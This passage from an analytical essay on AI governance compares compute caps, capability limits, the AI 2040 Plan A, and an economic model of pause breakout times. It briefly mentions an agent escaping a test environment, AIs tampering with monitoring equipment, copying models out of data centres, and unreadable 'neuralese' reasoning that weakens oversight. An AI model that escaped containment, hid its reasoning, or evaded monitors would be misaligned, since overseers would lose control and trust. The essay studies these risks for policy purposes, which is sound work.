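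Counting chips by FLOP may also understate what newer ones can do for research. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, where models carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Developers rely on inference to generate synthetic data, do much of their post-training, and automate research. Chips bought to serve customers are well suited to that work.

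These corrections matter most for the largest stocks. If a state has 14 million chips, the main run is so short that breakout time consists almost entirely of research, engineering and post-training, and could easily be several months. If it has 10,000, the main run takes 290 days for 10^26 FLOP and eight years for 10^27, so those other steps matter much less. The formula therefore estimates breakout time fairly well for small hidden clusters but poorly for a great power that keeps all its chips.

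### The case for a cap

Supporters of a cap can accept all of this and still prefer it to a halt, partly because people could keep using AI. Doctors, programmers and companies that depend on today's models would lose nothing at first, and cloud companies could still earn money from their chips. Finke notes that broad restrictions would forgo potential benefits of AI development, and that most proposals therefore plan to end the restrictions eventually. The parties could also easily relax a cap in stages by raising the limit.

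For the same reason, governments may be more willing to agree to a cap than to a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on what chips are doing let permitted work continue and increase the political will for an agreement. A halt with a breakout time of two years protects nobody if no government accepts it. If the alternative is no agreement, even a cap with a short breakout time could help, because it would slow development for as long as the parties complied.

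Great powers might comply with a training cap for a long time. Finke expects them to observe an agreement mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, and thinks that reputation is worth more if trade brings continuing gains. A country that sells AI services abroad under a cap would risk losing that income by cheating. This may give a cap an advantage over a halt, under which the country would have less to lose. But a government that expected a dangerous model to give it a decisive advantage would probably not care much about lost sales.

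Caps could also shorten the time it takes to detect a violation. Owners who can use declared chips profitably have less reason to hide them, and inspectors can install equipment where the chips already are. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and mechanisms inside the chips. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of declared work to check that it produces the same result. If such a system caught a forbidden run within a few days, the other parties would know about it before most of the runs in the second table would finish.

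A limit on FLOP alone provides none of this. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every relevant chip is in a monitored facility, which is far from true today. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its public dataset covered only 26% of global AI computing capacity in March 2026. Inspectors with access to company records could account for much more, but they would have to find most of the chips before they could check what the chips were doing.

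They would also have to tell forbidden training from permitted work. The main training run of a large model should be fairly easy to recognise, because thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern for weeks. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, is harder to recognise because much of it consists of generating answers, which may look a lot like serving customers from outside.

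Hidden clusters are a smaller worry for a cap than diverted data centres, at least if a dangerous model needs a very large run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster just below that size would need about eight years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If 10^26 FLOP were enough for a dangerous model, the cluster would need less than ten months, and the worry would be much more serious.

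Faster detection does not help much in an open breakout, but a faster response would. Some proposals would let signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop development by withholding its key. That could cut response time to days and make a cap safe even with a short breakout time. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist, and a cautious negotiator shouldn't either, because each government would have to trust its rivals with the power to shut down infrastructure its economy depends on.

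A state could also leave legally. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal under extraordinary circumstances. Under a halt, a state would need part of that time to bring its chips back into use. Under a cap, its chips would already be running, so it could spend the four months on permitted experiments and start the main run on the day the notice expired.

### A cap on capability

Some developers now want to limit what models can do rather than the FLOP used to train them. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough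 safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman are concerned about a system that takes control of the future away from people, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a cap rather than a halt, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, but nobody can calculate a margin for it without the missing details.

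Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (the main training run). The model gives each token in a sample a probability p, based on the tokens before it. The average of −ln(p) over the sample is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models from going below a certain value.

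Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP because it improves when developers find better methods as well as when they use more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for pacing development but for this reason considers it much better than computation alone.

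Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. But he argues that loss has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit, mainly that it does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

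凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on his reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model. These comparisons depend on Anthropic's scale, but the differences are large, and they support the worry that post-training alone could take a permitted model across a dangerous threshold.

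Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no drawback by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. If the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what the agreement is meant to prevent, but each requires tests that a developer might manipulate or a model might detect.

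Even with better measures, a company that reached the limit would still have its chips, its researchers and their methods, and a saved copy of a model just below the threshold. Suppose OpenAI had stopped a run at 10^27 FLOP and the dangerous level were 2×10^27. It could reach that level in 33 days with half of the chips it used at the end of 2025, or in 17 days with all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost". A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage by holding competitors back too, but any of them could resume just as quickly.

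## The AI 2040 plan, in which monitored computing power keeps growing

Plan A is a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. Inspectors would monitor nearly all of the chips, and each country would be able to destroy the other's chips. The proposal comes from *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year story about how such an agreement might go, written by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the earlier AI 2027 scenario. The group offers the story as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) from 2030 to 2040.

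The agreement is meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A dangerous model under Plan A is therefore a superintelligence that someone builds before anyone knows how to make it safe. Breakout time is mostly the time this burst would take to produce one.

### The terms of the deal

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Since only a few companies design or make AI chips, the two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to the factories. Inspectors would also trace chips already bought by companies. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could find many of the others through sales records. The plan estimates that inspectors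 would find 98.5% of these chips, and that a secret project using the remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country could check what the chips were doing. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one to two years.

Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba could keep training and selling models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost all tasks, further gains would pause almost completely, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Huge numbers of these AIs would spend the pause working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. If they solved it, governments would give them some final powers, such as control over nuclear weapons,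 in about 2040. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander would let the AIs wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

Frontier developers would also have to publish their research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, lists model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques among what they would publish. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. A consortium of the participating countries would decide which published methods were too dangerous to use.

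### Why the authors want more chips

Plan A would steer developers towards more computation rather than better methods, partly because people could oversee the resulting systems more easily. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. A model might be more efficient if it reasoned in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read. If developers have plenty of chips, they can agree to avoid neuralese and make up for the lost efficiency with larger models.

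Chips in a guarded building are also easier to keep from a secret project than published methods, which its researchers could copy. A hidden cluster of a given size would also matter less as the monitored stock grew. A hundred thousand hidden chips could give a state a large advantage if everyone else had stopped using theirs, but probably not if everyone else had billions.

AI 2040 also puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years at about 50%. Alexander points out that Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which then expired in 2026. The plan is therefore for capable AIs to do as much safety research as possible while the deal holds, which requires chips to run them. AI 2040 rejects a near-complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, on the grounds that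 it would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

This reasoning implies, awkwardly, that if the deal is about as likely to fail as to survive, the chips that exist when it fails matter a great deal.

### How fast the chips would multiply

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, quotes growth rates from one of the plan's supplements. The stock of computing power would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 (about 0.7 orders of magnitude), and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040 (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude).

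Davidson rounds this to a 100-fold increase by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold increase by 2040. Three years at the first rate give a factor of about 125. A fourth year at that rate, followed by six years at 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, gives a further factor of 80, so the total is almost exactly 10,000. Under the supplement's range of rates for the slower years, the total could be from about 2,500 to 40,000.

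The scenario itself has a slightly lower limit. In a passage that *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, governments cap growth in chip and robot production at fourfold a year. Three years of fourfold growth would multiply the stock by 64 instead of 125, which makes little difference to the argument.

Either rate is well above the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity that Li found for a single recent year. Epoch AI notes that annual capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, and that building chips much faster would require dramatic economic changes. The AI 2040 plan predicts such changes, with American output growing by more than 80% a year from 2033 and robots doing much of the work.

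The scenario caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If all of those chips could work together at 40% utilisation, the main training run for a 10^29 FLOP model would take 14 hours. The same run would take 202 days on the chips that the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025.

### The compute-overhang objection

Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would feed an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. His calculation uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in computing power makes the explosion about five times as fast:

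length of the explosion = length in 2030 ÷ 5^n

Here n is the number of tenfold increases in computing power since 2030. Suppose the explosion would have taken a year in 2030. By 2033 computing power has grown 100-fold, so n is 2 and the explosion is 25 times as fast, taking about 15 days. By 2040 n is 4 and the explosion is 625 times as fast, taking 14 hours.

The result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate, which nobody has been able to test near this scale. The table shows the results for weaker effects.

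| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in computing power | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 23 days |
| Threefold | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| Fivefold | 15 days | 14 hours |

Experiments that take a fixed time also limit the speed-up. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong gave the example of an experiment that takes a week. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take about 37 days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. If it made up only 1%, the explosion would take about four days. The same 1% would raise the 2033 figure only from 15 days to 18.

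Fourteen hours is therefore probably an underestimate. But even in the slowest case in the table, breakout time falls from a year to just over three weeks, and the calculation leaves out several factors that would shorten it further. For example, a state that broke out after 2035 would start with models as good as the best human experts, and those models would be much closer to superintelligence than the models of 2030.

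Such a state could also use the methods that the consortium had banned. Companies would have to publish these methods even if nobody was allowed to use them, so a cheater could adopt them all almost at once. If the methods had the same effect as another tenfold increase in computing power, the fivefold rule implies that the 2033 explosion would take three days instead of 15.

Davidson also worries about how many projects could carry out a fast explosion. More companies and countries would acquire the necessary chips and methods during the 2030s. By 2040, countries other than the United States and China would own 45% of computing power. A government that suspected any of them of preparing a breakout might start first, so the overhang could help cause the breakdown that makes it dangerous.

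The strength of this objection depends on the danger without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, as Davidson supposes for the sake of argument, a faster one could hardly be much worse. The objection is much stronger if, without Plan A, a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether and the risk of extinction would have been about 10%, because Plan A could then cause the explosion it was supposed to prevent.

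*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main danger. If researchers learn more each year about aligning AI systems, an explosion in 2040 would start with better knowledge than one in 2030, even if it went much faster. People and AIs might also choose not to go at full speed. Both points are reasonable, but the second is less convincing for a race between two governments that have just stopped trusting each other.

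### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the overhang, which Davidson had raised while the plan was still a draft. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need a regular encrypted message from the other country to keep running.

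If China detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same to China's. Neither country could easily defend sites so close to its rival, so its best option might be to destroy its own equipment before the rival could seize it.

Each country would then have only the chips it had kept in "cold storage" out of its rival's reach. These stores would match what each country had before the deal, so by the fivefold rule an explosion would again take about a year. This is what AI 2040 means by calling progress under Plan A reversible. But the researchers would keep what they had learned, and might have copied their best models elsewhere.

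Plan A therefore allows a very short breakout time and relies on an even faster response. Suppose inspectors needed three days to confirm a violation and the rival needed two more days to destroy the chips. In 2033, the response would finish about 10 days before breakout. In 2040, with a breakout time of 14 hours, it would finish more than four days too late. Gan's economic model of a pause depends on a similar comparison. Under Plan A, detection and response would have to get faster every year to keep the margin from shrinking.

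### Detecting a violation

In an open breakout, the rival could immediately stop sending permission messages, but the chips would keep running until the last one expired. If each message were valid for a day, the whole explosion might happen in that time in 2040. So the messages would have to expire within an hour, but then a fault in the system could stop much of the economy.

Davidson thinks it would be very difficult to rule out secret misuse of declared chips. A cheater could tamper with the monitoring equipment, and might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in it. He suggests that developers everywhere train their AIs to refuse such work, but admits that people need to study the same weaknesses to fix them.

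The growth of the chip stock also makes inspection harder. By 2040, 0.01% of the world's chips would equal the whole stock of 2030. If a state could secretly divert 1%, it would have 100 times as much computing power as the whole world had in 2030. Growth thus makes a hidden cluster of fixed size less important, as the AI 2040 plan argues, but makes any given percentage of undetected cheating at declared sites far more dangerous. Inspectors would need to account for more than 98.5% of what the chips were doing, even though finding 98.5% of the chips might be an excellent result.

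Late detection might also leave the cheater with most of the benefit. Davidson describes a state that continually copies its latest models and research out of its data centres during the explosion. If the rival then destroyed the chips, the state would have a large head start in the race to rebuild. Alexander reports that the monitored sites' network connections would be so slow that copying a model would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices. These precautions are mainly meant to stop AIs from escaping, and they would stop a government only if its rival's inspectors could enforce them.

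### Destroying the chips quickly enough

A cheater could prepare for the response by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanisms in its chips, disrupting the rival's military, and flying in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests forbidding each country to keep military forces near its own sites or near the host country. For the American sites in Mongolia, that would presumably affect bases in Japan and South Korea, which the United States keeps for other reasons.

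Host countries would also have to agree. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, however good the economics. He suspects they would like it even less if they learned that China had chosen Canada because it would be an easy target for the United States.

The arrangement gets more complicated when other countries catch up. If Europe put some data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, neither the United States nor China could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to help stop a European breakout. If China and Europe broke out together, the United States could not destroy all of their chips.

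### Deciding to destroy the chips

Davidson is most concerned that a government would be able to respond to a violation but would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to strike back. Under Plan A, the country that kept the agreement has to strike first. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own, which would discourage it from punishing the violation.

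China might also be worse off in the race that followed. In 2040 the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If China enforced the deal and both countries lost their monitored chips as a result, they would fall back on cold storage, where the United States would have 80% of the total and China 8%. The United States would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much.

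The losses would go well beyond data centres, because a cheater with intact chip factories could quickly rebuild. It could also rebuild the factories if it still had its robots. Plan A confines the factories and robots to special zones within the rival's reach, so a full response would destroy most of the physical economy. In Alexander's account, citizens receive a yearly payment whose value depends on computing power, so destroying the chips would cut their income. Davidson points out that Nvidia persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

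Even an uncertain threat can deter, though. A government that saw a one-in-three chance of losing most of its economy might well decide not to cheat. It would be harder to deter if it expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, or if it feared that a rival was about to break out first.

Davidson's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking anyone. This would remove the delay and the temptation to do nothing. But the AIs would need a definition of a violation that both countries trusted, and it isn't clear that one exists. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, contrasts this with nuclear war, where radar can show whether missiles are in the air. Evidence for a forbidden intelligence explosion would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree.

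The same review warns that governments might destroy each other's chips for unrelated reasons. China could gain from both countries losing their chips if its economy depended less on AI than America's. A confused or unstable leader could also give the order. The review says the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one of the plan's episodes, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China gives way.

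One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was right. He considered public research and mutual destruction a significant improvement over no agreement, even if countries had to handle each dispute as it came up. He offered to adopt any better structure that someone proposed. That may be fair for a first draft, but governments would probably want to know how to resolve disagreements before they put most of their economies within a rival's reach.

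### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson proposes roughly the opposite of Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better methods. If the chip stock stayed at its 2030 level, an explosion in 2040 would still take about a year under the fivefold rule. It would actually be shorter because the permitted models and methods would have improved. But inspectors would have far fewer chips to monitor, and fewer countries could carry out a fast explosion.

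The main drawback is weaker oversight. Developers with few chips would have more reason to use neuralese, and would need to use it earlier, with weaker AIs to help them make it safe. Davidson answers that somebody will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Plan A would postpone that work until AIs are more capable, which may well be safer, but only if the deal lasts long enough.

Better methods would also leak to secret projects. Davidson would respond with stronger security and favour methods that work only on very large clusters. Developers could also tailor their software so closely to their own chips that it would run badly on others. These measures might help a good deal, but a secret project would still learn which ideas work, which could save its researchers a lot of time.

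He does not claim to know which approach is safer, but he would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If researchers found they could not trust models that use neuralese, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If governments started with hardware and later found they could not detect violations in time, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that many people depended on. By waiting, they could also learn whether inspectors can find all secret projects and whether countries would let AIs decide when to destroy the chips.

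This argument is persuasive for chips, because governments can dismantle a data centre, however unwillingly. It is weaker for methods, because they can't undo a discovery. After a few years of software progress, secret projects could have methods good enough to make a small number of chips dangerous, and more hardware at the monitored sites would not change that. The choice between a freeze and Plan A depends partly on which danger is larger. The risk that a state breaks out with declared chips favours a freeze, while the risk that a hidden project gains from better methods favours Plan A.

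Plan A would also let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and give it access to American methods. Davidson fears that China would then be in a much stronger position to win a race if the deal failed. A hardware freeze would roughly preserve the balance before the deal, in which the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. American negotiators would presumably prefer the freeze, but China would have much less reason to sign.

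## A model of a pause in which the time to respond shrinks

If two countries pause AI development but keep building chips, each could break out a little faster every month, even though its best AI model stays the same. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long such a pause could last. He uses Plan A as his example, but his model applies to any agreement that stops research and lets chip stocks grow.

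### A leader and a follower

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. The pause starts when the leader has an AI that can automate machine learning engineering. Both countries then stop working on capabilities but continue safety research, so the gap between their best models stays the same. Each country's computing power doubles every six months.

The follower breaks the agreement by secretly resuming development, and its breakout succeeds when it overtakes the leader's frozen model. A dangerous model is therefore any model better than the leader's best, and breakout time is the time the follower needs to catch up.

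The follower can catch up through its own research, which gets faster as it gains chips. It can also learn from the leader, for example by copying its methods or training on its models' output. Gan calls this diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the follower runs out of things to copy.

If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

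T* is the catch-up time in months, and ln is the natural logarithm. G₀ is the capability gap when the leader stops, on a scale from 0 for the AI that automates machine learning engineering to 1 for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, and a is the distance it covers each month through its own research. u is the follower's initial rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate from its own research, so a follower with u = 4 initially gets four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

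The formula comes from adding the two kinds of progress. Own research closes a fixed amount, a, of the remaining gap G each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, so the gap shrinks by a + δG per month. T* is the time at which G reaches zero.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, u is 3.9 and δ is 13.2% a month. The follower would then close the gap in ln(4.9)/0.132 = 1.59/0.132 ≈ 12 months. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would close the same gap in six months. A country that depends on copying is slower to overtake a rival that has stopped because it has to cover the last part of the gap by itself.

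Gan took the assumption of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements, and Gan chose values for δ and a that reproduce them. The model therefore can't confirm that a follower would need a year and can only show how the catch-up time changes during a pause.

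### Why the catch-up time falls

In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI models. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. If computing power doubles every six months, research speed doubles every year, even with the same AI model.

A follower that cheats on the first day of the pause catches up in 12 months. If it waits until month 12, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits until month 24, it needs 5.74. By month 24 it has 16 times as many chips, and its own research starts four times as fast. The catch-up time falls by only about half because diffusion in the model does not depend on chips.

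Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development. The margin is this window minus the detection time.

A standard that negotiators set on the first day can therefore become useless. Suppose it requires inspectors to detect any violation within a year. If the follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors notice ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they noticed.

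### The price of monitoring

Gan then asks whether two governments would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Each of them can pause or secretly advance, and the outcome has a value for each country:

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

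Both countries do better under mutual restraint than in a race, but without monitoring, each would do better by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* had suggested judging agreements by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning, and Gan quantifies a similar idea.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make against a country that was cheating. Over a window of w months, they catch a cheater with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, and the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of winning 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

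m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

The symbol ξ measures how tempting it is to break out. Because the window w is in the denominator, halving it doubles the monitoring m that a pause needs. At the start, when the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 findings a month. By month 24, it must be at least 0.067.

Each unit of m reduces each country's payoff by 27 units of value. Cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Deterring cheating requires that much monitoring when the window is 6.89 months, which the follower's window reaches in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would prefer a race to the monitoring required.

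The date is sensitive to most of the inputs. In the table, each row changes one of them.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement at any time |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
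| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

The calculation ends at 31.8 months because the pause is supposed to last 36 months, and after month 31.8 it would end before a cheater could catch up. Cheaper monitoring would make almost the whole pause workable, which supports investing in inspection technology before restricting chips. The safety research helps by making mutual restraint less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so governments are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more to prevent cheating.

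This kind of deterrence leaves a large chance that a breakout succeeds. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch a cheater in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough to deter cheating because a failed attempt would leave the cheater much worse off. But a government that cheated anyway, because it had misjudged the odds or valued victory more than Gan assumes, would succeed in 68% of cases. Cutting this to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the highest rate the countries would accept. Even at that highest acceptable rate, a breakout would escape timely detection about half the time.

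Since the leader responds by restarting its own programme, even a positive margin leaves both countries racing. In the example, that race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, compared with 10% if both keep pausing.

### Rivals that are more alike

The follower in the main example is weak. Gan calculates that the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and did not depend on diffusion would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could not start at the baseline cost, but it could at half that cost, because the necessary window would be only 3.45 months.

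A larger lead can make up for this. To start with the necessary 6.89 months, the leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal computing power, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

If the two countries also have equally capable models, catch-up time is zero, since a cheater is ahead as soon as it makes any progress. Gan therefore supposes that a breakout succeeds once the cheater has moved as far as a country developing at full speed would have moved in the first Δ months without a pause. The window in month d of the pause is then

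τ(d) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. If capacity doubles every year, γ is ln(2)/12, or about 0.0578. The term e^(γΔ) − 1 is the growth in research capacity over Δ months, and e^(−γd) accounts for the chips accumulated by month d.

If Δ = 12 and d = 12, then e^(γΔ) − 1 is 1 and e^(−γd) is one half, because research capacity doubles in a year. The window is 17.3 × ln(1.5), or 7.02 months, and falls to 3.86 months by month 24. The agreement can hold until month 12.4, six months earlier than in the main example. If a six-month lead were decisive, the agreement could not hold at all.

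These results matter for Plan A because the plan would bring China close to the United States in both chips and methods. Its pause would last about five years, from 2035 to 2040, but the chip stock would grow by a factor of only about 1.26 to 2 a year during the pause, well below Gan's fourfold rate. If the formula uses these slower rates and otherwise keeps Gan's assumptions, an agreement between equals could hold for 22 months at the fastest rate and about 60 months at the slowest. Only the slowest rate would let the agreement last for the whole pause, and it would barely do so.

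Gan's rate may also be too fast for today's industry. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that the computation used to train machine learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but training computation is a different quantity from the number of chips in operation. Li found 2.6-fold annual growth in computing capacity, which implies a doubling time of almost nine months. At that rate, the window between equals in month 24 would be about 5.3 months instead of 3.9.

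### If the chips stop multiplying

In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because the chip stock grows. Gan does not examine a pause that freezes or reduces the stock, but his assumptions are enough to calculate the effect of one. The results below are a new calculation for equal rivals with Δ = 12.

At full speed, research capacity would have doubled during those 12 months, so the total work would have equaled 17.3 months of research at the initial capacity. If the chip stock never grows, a cheater needs 17.3 months no matter when it breaks out. In the main example, which has a weaker follower, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months.

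Now suppose the chip stock halves every two years, perhaps because factories have closed and old chips fail. By the square-root rule, research capacity halves every four years. At the start, all the research the chips could ever do would equal 69 months of work at the initial capacity. After eight years, only 17.3 months' worth would remain, which is exactly what a breakout requires. After that, a breakout would be impossible because the chips would wear out before the cheater finished.

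This assumes that the stock of chips keeps shrinking after the state breaks out. A state that could repair or replace failed chips would keep the capacity it had at breakout, and the last column of the table shows how long such a state would need.

| Month of the pause | Chips double every six months | Chip stock fixed | Chips halve every two years | Same, but the decline stops at breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
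| 0 | 12.0 months | 17.3 months | 19.9 months | 17.3 months |
| 12 | 7.0 months | 17.3 months | 24.4 months | 20.6 months |
| 24 | 3.9 months | 17.3 months | 30.2 months | 24.5 months |
| 48 | 1.0 month | 17.3 months | 48.0 months | 34.6 months |
| 96 | 2 days | 17.3 months | Impossible | 69.2 months |

The table strongly supports controlling the number of chips in any pause meant to last for years. But it leaves out two things that could change that conclusion. First, researchers may find better methods during the pause, perhaps in safety work that both countries permit, which would shrink the window even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

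The other is cost, because a country that stops buying chips or switches them off loses income it would keep under a pause that restricts only research. This makes cooperation less valuable, so governments are more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, and they need a longer window. If a freeze reduced the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.1, the necessary window would rise from 6.89 to 17.0 months, just below the 17.3 that the freeze provides. If the value fell to 2.0, the necessary window would be 21.3 months and the freeze would fail from the first day.

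With these numbers, a freeze works only if it uses up at most about a quarter of the gain from cooperating. Supporters of caps could reasonably say that lost income is a security problem as well as an economic one. Supporters of halts could answer that governments that fear AI more would also value restraint more, and that a pause fails after a year or two anyway if the number of chips keeps growing.

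### How much removing chips helps

The value of removing chips depends on what the cheater needs them for. If it already knows how to build a dangerous model and only has to complete one training run of fixed size, losing 99% of its chips makes breakout take 100 times as long. If it still has to do research, the effect is smaller. Under Gan's square-root assumption, the same cut makes research take only 10 times as long. Forethought applied to Plan A the rule that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, which implies a 25-fold slowdown.

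| Share of chips removed | Fixed training run | Research, fivefold rule | Research, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as long | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 times | 3.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 25 times | 10 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 125 times | 32 times |

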